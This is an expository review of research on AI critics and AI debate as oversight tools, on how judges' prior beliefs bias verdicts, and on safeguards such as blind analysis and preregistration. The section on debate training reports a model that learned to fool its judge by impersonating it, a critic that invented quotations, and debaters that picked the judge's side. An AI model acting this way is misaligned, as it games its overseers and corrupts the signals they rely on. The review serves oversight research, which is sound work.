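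A manager who ignores objections to outputs they agree with, and rejects outputs they disagree with whatever the critic finds, gains nothing from the critic. They end up with their own answer every time and are still right on 80 questions. The critic is most useful to a biased reviewer when it finds nothing wrong with an output the reviewer dislikes, and accepting such outputs is the easiest way for the manager to improve. These outputs are right 75% of the time (14.4 of 19.2), and accepting them would raise the manager's score from 80 to 89.6.

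Real critics almost always find something to criticize. Kim and colleagues asked their AI critics for up to five criticisms of each paper and received about four on average, even though every paper was eventually published. In such a list, a reviewer who wants to reject an output can nearly always find a sound objection, and one who wants to keep it can often find a false objection and use it to discredit the others. If each criticism independently has a 15% chance of being wrong, 56% of lists of five will contain at least one false criticism.

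The closest evidence that people use critiques unfairly comes from the 1979 death penalty experiment, in which students read objections to both studies and still favoured the one that agreed with their views. But the 1984 experiments found less bias when people were prompted to consider the opposite, so reviewers may use a critique more fairly if they also have to ask themselves how they would judge it had it favoured their side.

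Newer studies show how often people act on AI assessments, but not why. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then checked an AI system's assessments, some of which contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly challenged 10% of the correct assessments. They changed their own ratings in 17% of cases where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong. When they kept their ratings, it could have been out of attachment to their first opinion, but often they may have had no reason to change it.

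The same uncertainty applies in software companies. At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of an AI reviewer's comments, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025). The figure does not show how many of the other comments were wrong and how many were merely unwelcome. OpenAI had designed the system to make fewer false objections, even if it missed more real problems, so that programmers would keep trusting it. In a talk about the system, *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz also warned that developers may rely on it too much.

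A critique can also replace the reviewer's choice of issues with the AI's. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper using the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original ratings were 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but they may have been closer because everyone was reacting to the same list of problems. Adding more AI critics might not restore the variety. In Kim and colleagues' study, 21% of pairs of criticisms from different AI critics made the same point, compared with 3% for human referees.

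Elasky and colleagues studied whether AI judges check a critique before believing it. The judges had to decide whether a stronger model had solved a programming or logic problem. With three of the five pairs of models tested, adding a critic helped the judge recognise wrong solutions, and the critic's opening statement gave almost all the benefit of a longer exchange between the two AIs. With the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. One of these judges checked the solution itself in at least 67% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in at most 31% with one.

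Human reviewers may behave differently, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) suggests. A direct test of the objection would record what reviewers believe, then give them true and false critiques, some favouring their belief and some opposing it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial fairly close to this. Fifty students will complete a review, then either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The trial will measure whether feedback helps them find major problems without adding false ones. If the researchers also recorded which conclusion each student hoped the paper would reach, they could see whether students ignore sound criticism of results they like.

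## AI debate before judges who already hold a view

A critic that only looks for faults gives the reviewer reasons to reject an output, but a reviewer who likes the output can ignore them. In a debate, two AI advocates try to win by arguing for different answers, and the reviewer judges between them. Experiments suggest that debate mainly keeps people from abandoning correct initial answers. It is less effective at changing the minds of people who start out wrong.

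### How a debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their judges. A debate has four steps:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each gives an answer.
3. They take turns to support their own answer and attack the other one.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which system won.

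Training rewards each system for winning, and one system's win is the other's loss. After training, users can stop at the second step and take the answer, because the systems should have learned to give answers that survive a challenge.

Suppose one system tells the furniture manager that demand for chairs is recovering because orders rose in spring. The other replies that a single school placed most of those orders. The manager could not have searched thousands of orders for this problem, but can easily check how many came from that school.

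Debate assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If so, each system's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. The original proposal had judges vote automatically against any debater they caught lying. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, dropped this rule for their human debaters, who could make honest mistakes such as misreading a story. Without the rule, judges must decide for themselves how much a false statement matters, which leaves more room for their own views.

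Debate has weaknesses even with an open-minded judge. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater hides a flaw so well that its opponent can only guess where it is. One proposed remedy is cross-examination, in which a debater may erase its opponent's memory of the debate, ask it whether some statement is true, and bring the answer back into the debate. Without that memory, the opponent can't tailor its answer to its case and may contradict itself. The paper also mentions Irving and Askell's suggestion that debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability.

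Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer the researchers assign. The assigned answer is right about half the time, so a judge gains nothing by always agreeing with the AI.

### How a prior belief can defeat the better argument

The claim that lies are harder to defend than the truth doesn't account for what the judge already believes. Suppose the judge is 80% sure of a wrong answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. The honest debater makes the better case, strong enough to leave a neutral judge 75% sure of the truth (odds of 3 to 1). Combined with the judge's prior belief, this gives odds of 4 to 3 for the wrong answer. The judge is now only 57% sure of the wrong answer but still votes for it, so the dishonest debater wins with the weaker case.

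This judge has made no error in reasoning, and a judge with confirmation bias would be even harder to persuade. Either way, a developer who trains on the verdict rewards the wrong answer, as can happen in RLHF.

A debater that can choose its side therefore has a reason to choose the judge's. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, tested this on 145 questions with no factual answer, such as moral dilemmas. They told each of four models about a judge who would probably disagree with the model's own view, then let it pick a side. The models tended to pick the judge's side.

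The models were nevertheless more persuasive when they argued for the view they had expressed earlier, which gives some support to the claim about lying. But the judge in these debates was another AI instructed to be objective, so its verdicts don't show how the person in the description would have voted.

### Judges with views on COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on people with known views about the pandemic. They chose 68 judges from 650 candidates, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers.

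Judges first said whether they thought a claim was true and how sure they were. In the 448 debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o then argued opposite sides for three rounds, and the judge could question them. In the 448 consultancy sessions, one copy argued for its assigned side. The AI systems had relevant sources to cite in both kinds of session.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. The gain from debate was similar for mainstream judges (6.9 points) and sceptics (7.0 points). The 15.2-point figure that the paper's abstract gives for mainstream judges is the gap between their final accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%), not their improvement from debate.

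Consultancy, in which a single AI advises the judge, lowered the accuracy of mainstream judges by 7.5 points and raised that of sceptics by 5.0. Sceptics' final accuracy was 4.7 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but the difference was not statistically significant. More than half of it was present before the AI argued anything, as sceptics in the debate sessions started 2.7 points ahead.

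Judges' general views on the pandemic were a poor predictor of their answers. Before the debates, mainstream judges were right 64.2% of the time and sceptics 62.0%. A judge who believes that masks work, for example, may still not know whether cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. A judge's first answer to the claim itself is a better measure of prior belief.

Debate was least likely to correct a judge's wrong first answer when the judge was confident in it, which is when correction was most needed. It corrected 62% of wrong first answers when the judge's confidence was below 40 out of 100, 50% when it was between 40 and 70, and 33% when it was above 70. An unbiased judge would also be harder to move from a confident answer, so the pattern doesn't prove confirmation bias. But two-thirds of the confident mistakes remained after a debate in which one side argued for the correct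 answer.

### Judges who gave up right answers

The judges had other failings besides stubbornness. The table breaks down the results of the consultancy sessions by whether the judge's first answer and the consultant's position were right.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right** | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| **Right** | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
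| **Wrong** | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| **Wrong** | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Judges abandoned a right answer about half the time when a consultant argued against it. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance, but in their data judges changed their answer in 60% of the sessions where the consultant disagreed with them. Judges had some ability to tell good arguments from bad, since they gave way more often to consultants who were right than to those who were wrong. But they corrected 79 wrong answers and abandoned 85 right ones, so they would have done slightly better by never changing their minds.

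Judges became overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the truth. Lower is better, and answering "50%" every time would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy.

However, a consultant that is wrong half the time is a weak baseline for debate. Elasky and colleagues point out that forcing an AI to defend answers it would not endorse can make consultancy look worse than it is. In the table, judges ended up right 84% of the time with a right consultant and 37% with a wrong one. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right about 70% of the time, they would be as accurate as they were with debate.

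That calculation assumes the adviser's mistakes are unrelated to the judge's beliefs. A sycophantic adviser would mostly take the judge's side. In the sessions where the consultant happened to do so, accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 61.3%. Debate guarantees that a mistaken judge hears the case against their view, whereas the furniture manager's AI system had stopped making the case against the manager's view by the fourth request.

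### Unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with a total of 507 participants, testing them on subjects they were unlikely to know well. Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then chose between two specific statements, one true and one false, that fitted these general beliefs. In the aircraft example, these were about American policy in the 1970s.

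In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate, so earlier debates could not influence them. The share who chose the true statement went from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Another 80 people questioned a single consultant, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

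Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not. But they report no direct test between the two for human judges, and an improvement in only one group does not establish a difference between the groups. The debate group's final accuracy was 8.9 points higher, which could easily be chance with groups this small. Measured by change from each group's starting accuracy, debate's lead was 18.8 points. This lead is just significant in a simple test on the published counts (p of about 0.03), before correction for the many other comparisons in the paper. The debate group also started ten points lower, so some of its gain may be recovery from a start that was low by chance.

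The direct evidence that debate beats consultancy for human judges therefore comes mainly from Rahman and colleagues. But judges changed their minds in very similar ways in the two studies. The table shows the share of all judgments that moved in each direction. The figures for Rahman and colleagues' sceptics are calculated from the published totals.

| Judges | Protocol | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
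|---|---|---|---|
| **Rahman and colleagues, mainstream** | Debate | 15.5% | 8.6% |
| | Consultancy | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| **Rahman and colleagues, sceptical** | Debate | 17.6% | 10.6% |
| | Consultancy | 19.9% | 14.9% |
| **Carro and colleagues** | Debate | 20.7% | 4.3% |
| | Consultancy | 20.0% | 22.5% |

Judges corrected about as many of their mistakes with debate as with consultancy. Debate did better only because judges who started with the right answer were more likely to keep it. In a debate, a mistaken judge always hears someone argue for the right answer, but also hears someone argue against it. A consultant argues for the right answer only about half the time, but nobody argues against it when that happens.

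In Carro and colleagues' debates, people with a false general belief improved more than those with a true one. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, which is still worse than tossing a coin, while accuracy in the other group rose from 61.7% to 70.2%. Neither change was significant on its own after correction for multiple tests, and people who start lower have more room to improve.

Another 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. For instance, someone who learned from a debate on aviation policy that supersonic airliners had existed should be better at judging a statement about a later accident. Carro and colleagues suggest that the debate also helped people answer the different question, because they finished with almost the same accuracy (58.4%) as those who answered the question under debate. But 58.4% was not significantly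 better than guessing, and the comparison between the two groups had a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

### AI judges with an implanted belief

Human judges are too slow and expensive to assess every output a developer wants to train on, so many developers use AI judges. Carro and colleagues tested several AI judges whose instructions included a true or false general belief. The table shows how often each judge chose the true specific statement before and after a debate.

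| AI judge | With a true belief | With a false belief |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4** | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| **GPT-5.2** | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| **GPT-4o** | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash** | 99.0% → 100% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| **Gemini 2.5 Pro** | 97.0% → 100% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

The debate strengthened whichever belief the researchers had implanted in GPT-5.2, and perhaps in Claude Sonnet 4. Lord and colleagues reported similar polarization among students in 1979, but later experiments with people have mostly failed to reproduce it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro moved towards the truth whichever belief they had been given. The worst result came from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model whose accuracy fell from 30.7% to 4.1% under the strongest method of implanting a false belief.

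The judges were models instructed to hold a belief, which is not the same as believing it. The researchers told them to answer from the assigned point of view, but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that stuck to the false belief may have been giving more weight to the first of these instructions.

Results without implanted beliefs were also mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite significant. Carro and colleagues tested both debate and consultancy only with Claude Sonnet 4, and debate did no better. They suggest debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. These models probably knew most of the facts already, so they had little to learn and could still be misled.

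Rahman and colleagues found better results with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic views of their human participants, and it judged 77.3% of claims correctly after a debate. When the debaters also had this information, the figure was 78.5%. So knowing the judge's views did not help the debaters mislead it, although they could not choose which side to defend.

### Panels of judges

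A panel could reduce the influence of any one person's belief. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%, the second being the highest final accuracy of any method they tried with people.

The researchers formed the groups afterwards from existing answers, so the result shows the effect of counting votes without any discussion. Majority voting favors whichever answer each judge is already more likely to give, which explains most of the result. If three judges are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 65% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 35% of the time.

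A panel's accuracy therefore depends heavily on its members' prior beliefs. With weighted voting after the debate, groups were right 86.1% of the time when most members held a true general belief and 44.4% of the time when most held a false one. If an organisation picks three reviewers from the same department, they may all make the same mistake.

Weighting judges by confidence makes sense only if confident judges are more often right, and after a debate they were. Among judges who gave their confidence as at least 75 out of 100, 74% had chosen the true statement, compared with 61% of all judges.

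In another of the experiments, 127 people judged a debate alone and then discussed it in small groups. Their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 after the discussion, but their accuracy did not improve (63.0% before, 62.2% after). So if a board hears that three reviewers became surer of an output after discussing it, the board learns very little from their added confidence.

Carro and colleagues gave two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 one belief and a third copy the opposite belief, then had them discuss the debate. Copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, minority copies changed their answer 54% of the time and majority copies 5%, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven judges with different models and personas. The experiment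 changed the models and personas together, so it is unclear which helped.

### Arguments that exploit the judge

The debaters in these experiments argued mostly from evidence, but a system trained to win might find that other methods work better. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested four of them: longer speeches, jargon, faulty logic, and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to rely too much on the first thing they hear.

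The researchers used four detective stories. In each debate, one AI accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches with one of the four methods and left the other side's unchanged. Each of 369 people read one debate, without the original story, and named the suspect they thought was guilty. They earned a bonus for a correct answer.

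The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, with a margin of error from 2.9 to 14.2. That is comparable to the 6.9 points debate added in the COVID-19 experiment. The estimates for the four methods ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

Liu and colleagues kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so ordinary jargon or padding may have a smaller effect. But training would select arguments in a similar way, by reinforcing those that had won before.

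Liu and colleagues did not test confirmation bias because it is hard to manipulate through text alone. They also didn't ask participants whom they suspected before the debate. The weakness they found is therefore separate from confirmation bias, though it could add to the effect of a prior belief. A judge who already favours an answer may more readily accept jargon or bad logic that supports it, but none of these studies measured that.

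Participants named the culprit correctly 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of speaking order, but the order was fixed within each story. The side accusing the culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two, and the stories where it went first may have been easier. In the 2025 experiments with AI debaters, the second speaker had the advantage and could reply to the first speaker's argument.

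Noticing the manipulation might protect judges. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias only after the verdict, and people who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased. What judges paid attention to may be a more useful clue, since those who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who relied on things like motive.

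### Training models by debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train models, but most experiments have only used it to help a judge decide. In training, a judge's mistake can matter more when it endorses a bad answer than when it rejects a good one, because the model then learns to produce more bad answers like it rather than just missing a reward.

In the three pairings of models where Elasky and colleagues' critic helped, AI judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with consultancy, and rejected right answers about as often. The comparison was fairer than usual because the consultant defended its own answer instead of an assigned one. Elasky and colleagues did not train a model with the judges' verdicts.

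In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on difficult mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model wrote a solution and earned more reward the more often the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which argued that the solution was wrong and earned reward whenever the judge rejected it.

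Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without a critic. The stability matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

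The critic didn't become honest, though. One version of its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to quibble with them anyway because only rejections earned it a reward. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every debate, and Kenton and colleagues had to limit each critique to 150 words. They think a critic will learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. Giving the model a chance to reply offset much of the harm.

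Other results from 2026 are less encouraging. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the model's solutions improved but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference partly to easier problems, which the model in that experiment could mostly solve before training. In a third experiment, by Gould and colleagues, adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising it to win added little.

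Mathematics is also a favourable test, since a judge can check a disputed step. Kenton and colleagues expect sound reasoning to be harder to tell from persuasive or sycophantic argument on subjects without a clear right answer. Even in mathematics, the critic they trained learned to recognise correct solutions but improved only slowly at convincing the judge of the truth, perhaps because the judge was stubborn or inconsistent.

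None of these training experiments gave the judge a mistaken belief at the start, but Carro and colleagues' results with people suggest what a model might learn from such judges. In their main debate experiment, people with a true general belief chose the true statement in 33 of 47 verdicts, and people with a false one chose it in 20 of 45. A debater that always defended the truth would have won 53 of the 92 verdicts (58%). A debater that knew each judge's general belief and always argued for the statement that fitted it would have won 58 (63%).

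Five extra wins could be chance, but training can amplify a small advantage, just as it can amplify raters' preferences. Developers could weaken debaters' incentive to appeal to a judge's existing views by hiding the judge's identity from them and choosing judges with different views, unless almost every available judge shares the same mistake.

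## Fixing the standard before the output is seen

Hiding the judge's identity from the debaters limits how an AI system can use the judge's beliefs. An organisation can also limit how judges use their own beliefs, by hiding information from them or making them commit to a standard in advance. The furniture manager had not decided how many forecasts to request or what growth would count as a recovery, and so could change both after every answer. Physicists, forensic scientists, doctors and statisticians have developed procedures that remove some of this freedom.

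### Hiding the result from the analyst

In a blind analysis, researchers decide how to process their data before they can see the result. *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) describes an early case from 1932, when Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus. Dunnington asked his machinist to make it about 340 degrees and did not learn the exact angle until he had finished the analysis. Until then he could correct errors, but he couldn't calculate whether a correction brought him closer to the value he expected.

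Modern experiments do this with software. The KTeV experiment measured a tiny asymmetry between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. Its program added a secret random number to the result and sometimes reversed the result's sign. The number was typically several times larger than any plausible answer, so the analysts could watch the figure change without knowing what it meant. They removed the number a week before announcing the result.

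Blinding prevents the manager's stopping rule. Klein and Roodman call the error this rule causes stopping bias, and think it is probably the most common form of experimenter's bias in their field. Blinding also stops analysts from tuning small choices. In one of their examples, an analyst applies ten filters to the data, and each filter keeps 1% more events than it should in the region where a signal might appear. With 2,500 events and no real signal, the analyst would see an apparent signal of about three standard deviations, which chance alone would produce roughly once in 700 experiments.

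A forecast written in prose has no single number to disguise, but the company could show the manager the data and methods before the conclusion. The manager would then have to decide whether three years of sales data was enough before knowing what the forecast concluded. Mahoney's study gives some reason to expect this to help, since hiding the results from referees seemed to remove both their preference for welcome results and their penalty for unwelcome ones.

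Physicists disagree about what they may change after they see the result. According to *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020), an analysis is fully blind only if the collaboration accepts the result without changing any step. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish a result known to be wrong, and ask only that researchers disclose which steps came after the unblinding. Their rule suits AI review better, because a first draft may contain an obvious mistake. The manager could still ask for a revision, but the board would know that the manager had already read the conclusion.

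The evidence that blinding improves physics is mostly circumstantial. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) recounts how Luis Alvarez suggested a blind analysis to a group that claimed to have discovered free quarks. The group published no further results on them. Klein and Roodman compared past measurements of four quantities with the averages published at the time and with modern values. The measurements clustered closer to the old averages than to the modern values, but Klein and Roodman note that they selected the data and that shared techniques could have caused this pattern. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) urged other sciences to adopt blind analysis and wrote that researchers should test how well it and similar safeguards work.

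### Showing the evidence before the suspect

Some reviewers eventually have to see the information that could bias them. A fingerprint examiner, for example, has to look at the suspect's print, and may then start to see its features in a smudged mark from the crime scene. Dror (2025), in *Biased and Biasing*, describes a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, in which the examiner studies and documents the mark from the crime scene before seeing the suspect's print. The procedure also restricts which parts of the first analysis the examiner may change afterwards, and *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* adds that examiners should document any changes. The FBI's laboratory moved towards this order partly because an inquiry had found circular reasoning in its wrongful identification of a man named Mayfield.

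*Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* cites an experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. The experiment shows that background information sways experts, but it doesn't measure how much staged disclosure helps.

A common objection is that background information makes decisions more accurate. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a reply by Thompson, who modelled the whole process from examination to verdict. If irrelevant details lead examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, the risk of convicting an innocent person can rise markedly. Thompson's reply is weaker for the furniture manager, whose knowledge of the trade is relevant to the forecast.

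Staged disclosure can keep an examiner from forming an expectation about the suspect, but it cannot remove the manager's existing expectation of a recovery. It can still make the manager estimate growth from the sales figures before reading the AI's estimate. This records how the manager read the evidence before there was a conclusion to attack or defend.

### Second reviewers who don't know the first verdict

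A company can also ask a second reviewer, and it matters whether that person knows the first verdict. A randomized trial led by Joann Elmore measured this effect by having 149 pathologists interpret slides of skin biopsies twice, more than a year apart. In the second round, according to the University of Washington, they believed that another doctor had already reviewed every case, but they saw that doctor's diagnosis only for a random selection. The biopsies came from 90 patients, and according to Healio (2022), the pathologists made 5,322 interpretations in total.

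The pathologists' diagnoses shifted towards the earlier ones, and some pathologists went from a correct diagnosis to an incorrect one. Medical Xpress' *Prior diagnoses influence dermatopathologists' interpretations* (2022) reports similar findings among those who had said that earlier diagnoses did not influence them. Most participants preferred to see the first opinion. Hiding the earlier verdict is therefore more reliable than trusting reviewers who say they kept an open mind.

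Breast screening provides a larger but less controlled comparison. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) analysed the records of 1,119,191 women in England, where two readers examine each mammogram and a further review settles disagreements. Among women attending for the first time, when the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second agreed 74.7% of the time if they could see the first reader's verdict and 69.8% if they could not. When the first reader saw nothing wrong, the second recalled about 2.3% of women either way. The first verdict influenced the second reader only towards recall, perhaps because missing a cancer that a colleague has flagged is more frightening than recalling a woman unnecessarily.

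When the first reader's verdict was hidden from the second, 22.1% of the women recalled had cancer, compared with 20.6% when it was visible, and the rate of cancer detection was about the same. Part of this difference probably comes from the screening centres, because first readers also recalled fewer women where the second reader was blinded, although they could not have known the second reader's verdict. A Dutch study that Cooper and colleagues cite found a bigger benefit, with screening catching 83% of cancers when second readers were blinded and 76% when they were not. However, that programme did not review disagreements further, and blinding also led to more biopsies of harmless tissue.

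An independent second reader also adds false alarms. In *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, a study of 99,013 mammograms, the second readers recalled another 612 women. They found 82 more cancers and caused 530 more false alarms.

Dror reports that in April 2024 a court in Oregon excluded evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions, because the second examiner already knew those conclusions.

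Blinding the second reviewer does little good if they see only the output the first reviewer selected. A colleague who received the manager's fourth forecast without knowing the manager's opinion might judge it carefully and find it sound. Reviewers in Miao and colleagues' experiment passed most of the selectively reported analyses for the same reason. The colleague needs to see the first forecast, or all four.

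### Retry limits, logs and audits

A retry limit restricts the search itself by capping how many times the reviewer can ask for another output. In the earlier calculation, a single retry helped whenever the reviewer was right more often than not, but later retries helped only if the reviewer was more accurate than that. The case for a limit rests on this kind of calculation, not on trials with reviewers. A sensible limit would also count reworded requests as retries, since the manager never asked exactly the same question twice.

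Logging every attempt makes it possible to allow more retries, because the board can give less weight to an answer that took four attempts. The system should write the log automatically. A reviewer can still evade the log by practising on a private account and entering only the successful request, so the log is most reliable when the reviewer has no other access to the data.

From Meta's audits of its experiment agent, Daley and colleagues list three warning signs to look for in such a record: searching across metrics or time periods for a significant result, excluding data after seeing the results, and extending a running test after seeing them. Extending a test this way inflates false positives because a test that can run until it succeeds has more chances to succeed by luck.

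The audits distinguish between exploring and confirming. Employees may look anywhere when tracking down a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on the metrics, success criteria and duration they fixed before the test began. Without this distinction, an audit would flag much legitimate work. Meta's agent also produces formal reports from a template, and a report cannot be issued with an empty section, which makes it harder to omit an unwelcome part of an analysis without anyone noticing.

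Daley and colleagues do not report whether the audits reduced p-hacking. The closest measurement comes from Bertran and colleagues, whose AI auditor also rejected more than a fifth of the runs in which the prompt had not asked for confirmation. A company would therefore need people to examine the flagged sessions before accusing anyone.

### Registering an analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet

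Preregistration means recording the hypothesis, the exclusions and the planned analysis before collecting the data. It works because nobody can try out analyses on data that don't exist. This no longer holds when researchers use a language model to label or classify data, because they can run the model in private, find a prompt that gives the desired result, and then register that prompt.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah propose that researchers develop their prompts and settings on current models, then register them along with exact rules for which new models are eligible. The researchers then run the final analysis on the first eligible model released after registration.

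Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks where any reported effect would be false. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews as written by a person or by AI. The reviews were from 2020, before public chatbots were widely available. In the other, models judged which of two consecutive days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day had fewer about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. They counted a false effect when a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

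Configurations that produced a false effect on one model did not produce it on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. The researchers also followed their own protocol in March 2026, when the next eligible model was Grok 4.20. Six of the seven configurations that had produced a false effect on the previous model, GPT-5.4, did not produce it on Grok 4.20.

In the published results for the diary task, 24% of all valid tests produced a false effect (44 of 184). Configurations that had produced one on the previous model produced one again 27% of the time (12 of 44). Finding a configuration that worked on the current model therefore gave a p-hacker almost no advantage on the next one, as the protocol intends. In the review task, the figures were 12% (23 of 197) and 26% (6 of 23), so some of the advantage carried over.

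The protocol can't prevent false effects that nobody searched for. Four configurations that caused no false effect on GPT-5.4 caused one on Grok 4.20, and an honest researcher who had registered any of them would have reported a false finding. The threshold for counting a false effect was also low. Only 2 of the 44 false effects in the diary task reached 59%, the level that Thomas and colleagues give for statistical significance, so the experiment mostly tested shifts too small to help a p-hacker much.

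A determined researcher could register the configuration with the strongest false effect so far, or the one that had worked on the most models. The protocol blocked at least 60% of such attempts. It blocked at least half when the researcher used only one company's models, though some of those figures rest on very few cases. Someone could also secretly register many configurations and publish only the one that worked. Registries can discourage this by rejecting near-duplicates or by eventually making every registration public.

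The next model still seems to detect genuine effects. When the researchers built real differences into the diary data, it found them about as often as the original model did on a second run. The drawback is the wait for the next eligible model, which had a median of about ten days. The furniture manager could wait that long. They could write one request, state that growth of at least 3% would count as a recovery, and run it once on the next model.

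### Measuring whether a reviewer checks anything

Before adopting any of these safeguards, an organisation can test whether its reviewers need them. It gives them questions whose answers it already knows, records their responses, then shows them AI outputs and counts how many they accept. The results fall into four groups, according to whether the output was correct and whether it matched the reviewer's own answer.

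The table gives the acceptance rates of an invented reviewer and, below them, the results of the consultancy sessions in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment, restated as acceptance rates.

| | Agrees, correct | Agrees, wrong | Disagrees, correct | Disagrees, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Invented reviewer** | 95% | 90% | 40% | 30% |
| **Judges of COVID-19 claims** | 90% | 81% | 75% | 51% |

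Agreement with the invented reviewer's beliefs raises an output's acceptance rate by 55 percentage points when the output is correct and 60 when it is wrong. Correctness raises the rate by only 5 points when the output agrees with the reviewer and 10 when it doesn't.

An ordinary score would hide this. In the earlier example of 100 questions, where the reviewer and the AI are each right 80% of the time, this reviewer would accept 84% of the correct outputs and 42% of the wrong ones. Nearly all of that difference comes from the reviewer's prior belief, which is usually right, though it looks like the result of competent checking.

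A large effect of agreement is not a fault in itself, because even a sensible reviewer who had no way to check an output would favour one that matched their beliefs. The small effect of correctness is more worrying, because it means reading the output adds almost nothing to what the reviewer already thought.

The judges in the COVID-19 experiment did better. Their acceptance rose by 15 to 30 points when the AI agreed with them. Correctness raised it by 24 points when the AI disagreed with them, but by only about 9 when it agreed. They seem to have examined arguments more closely when they disagreed with the conclusion, as Edwards and Smith's students did.

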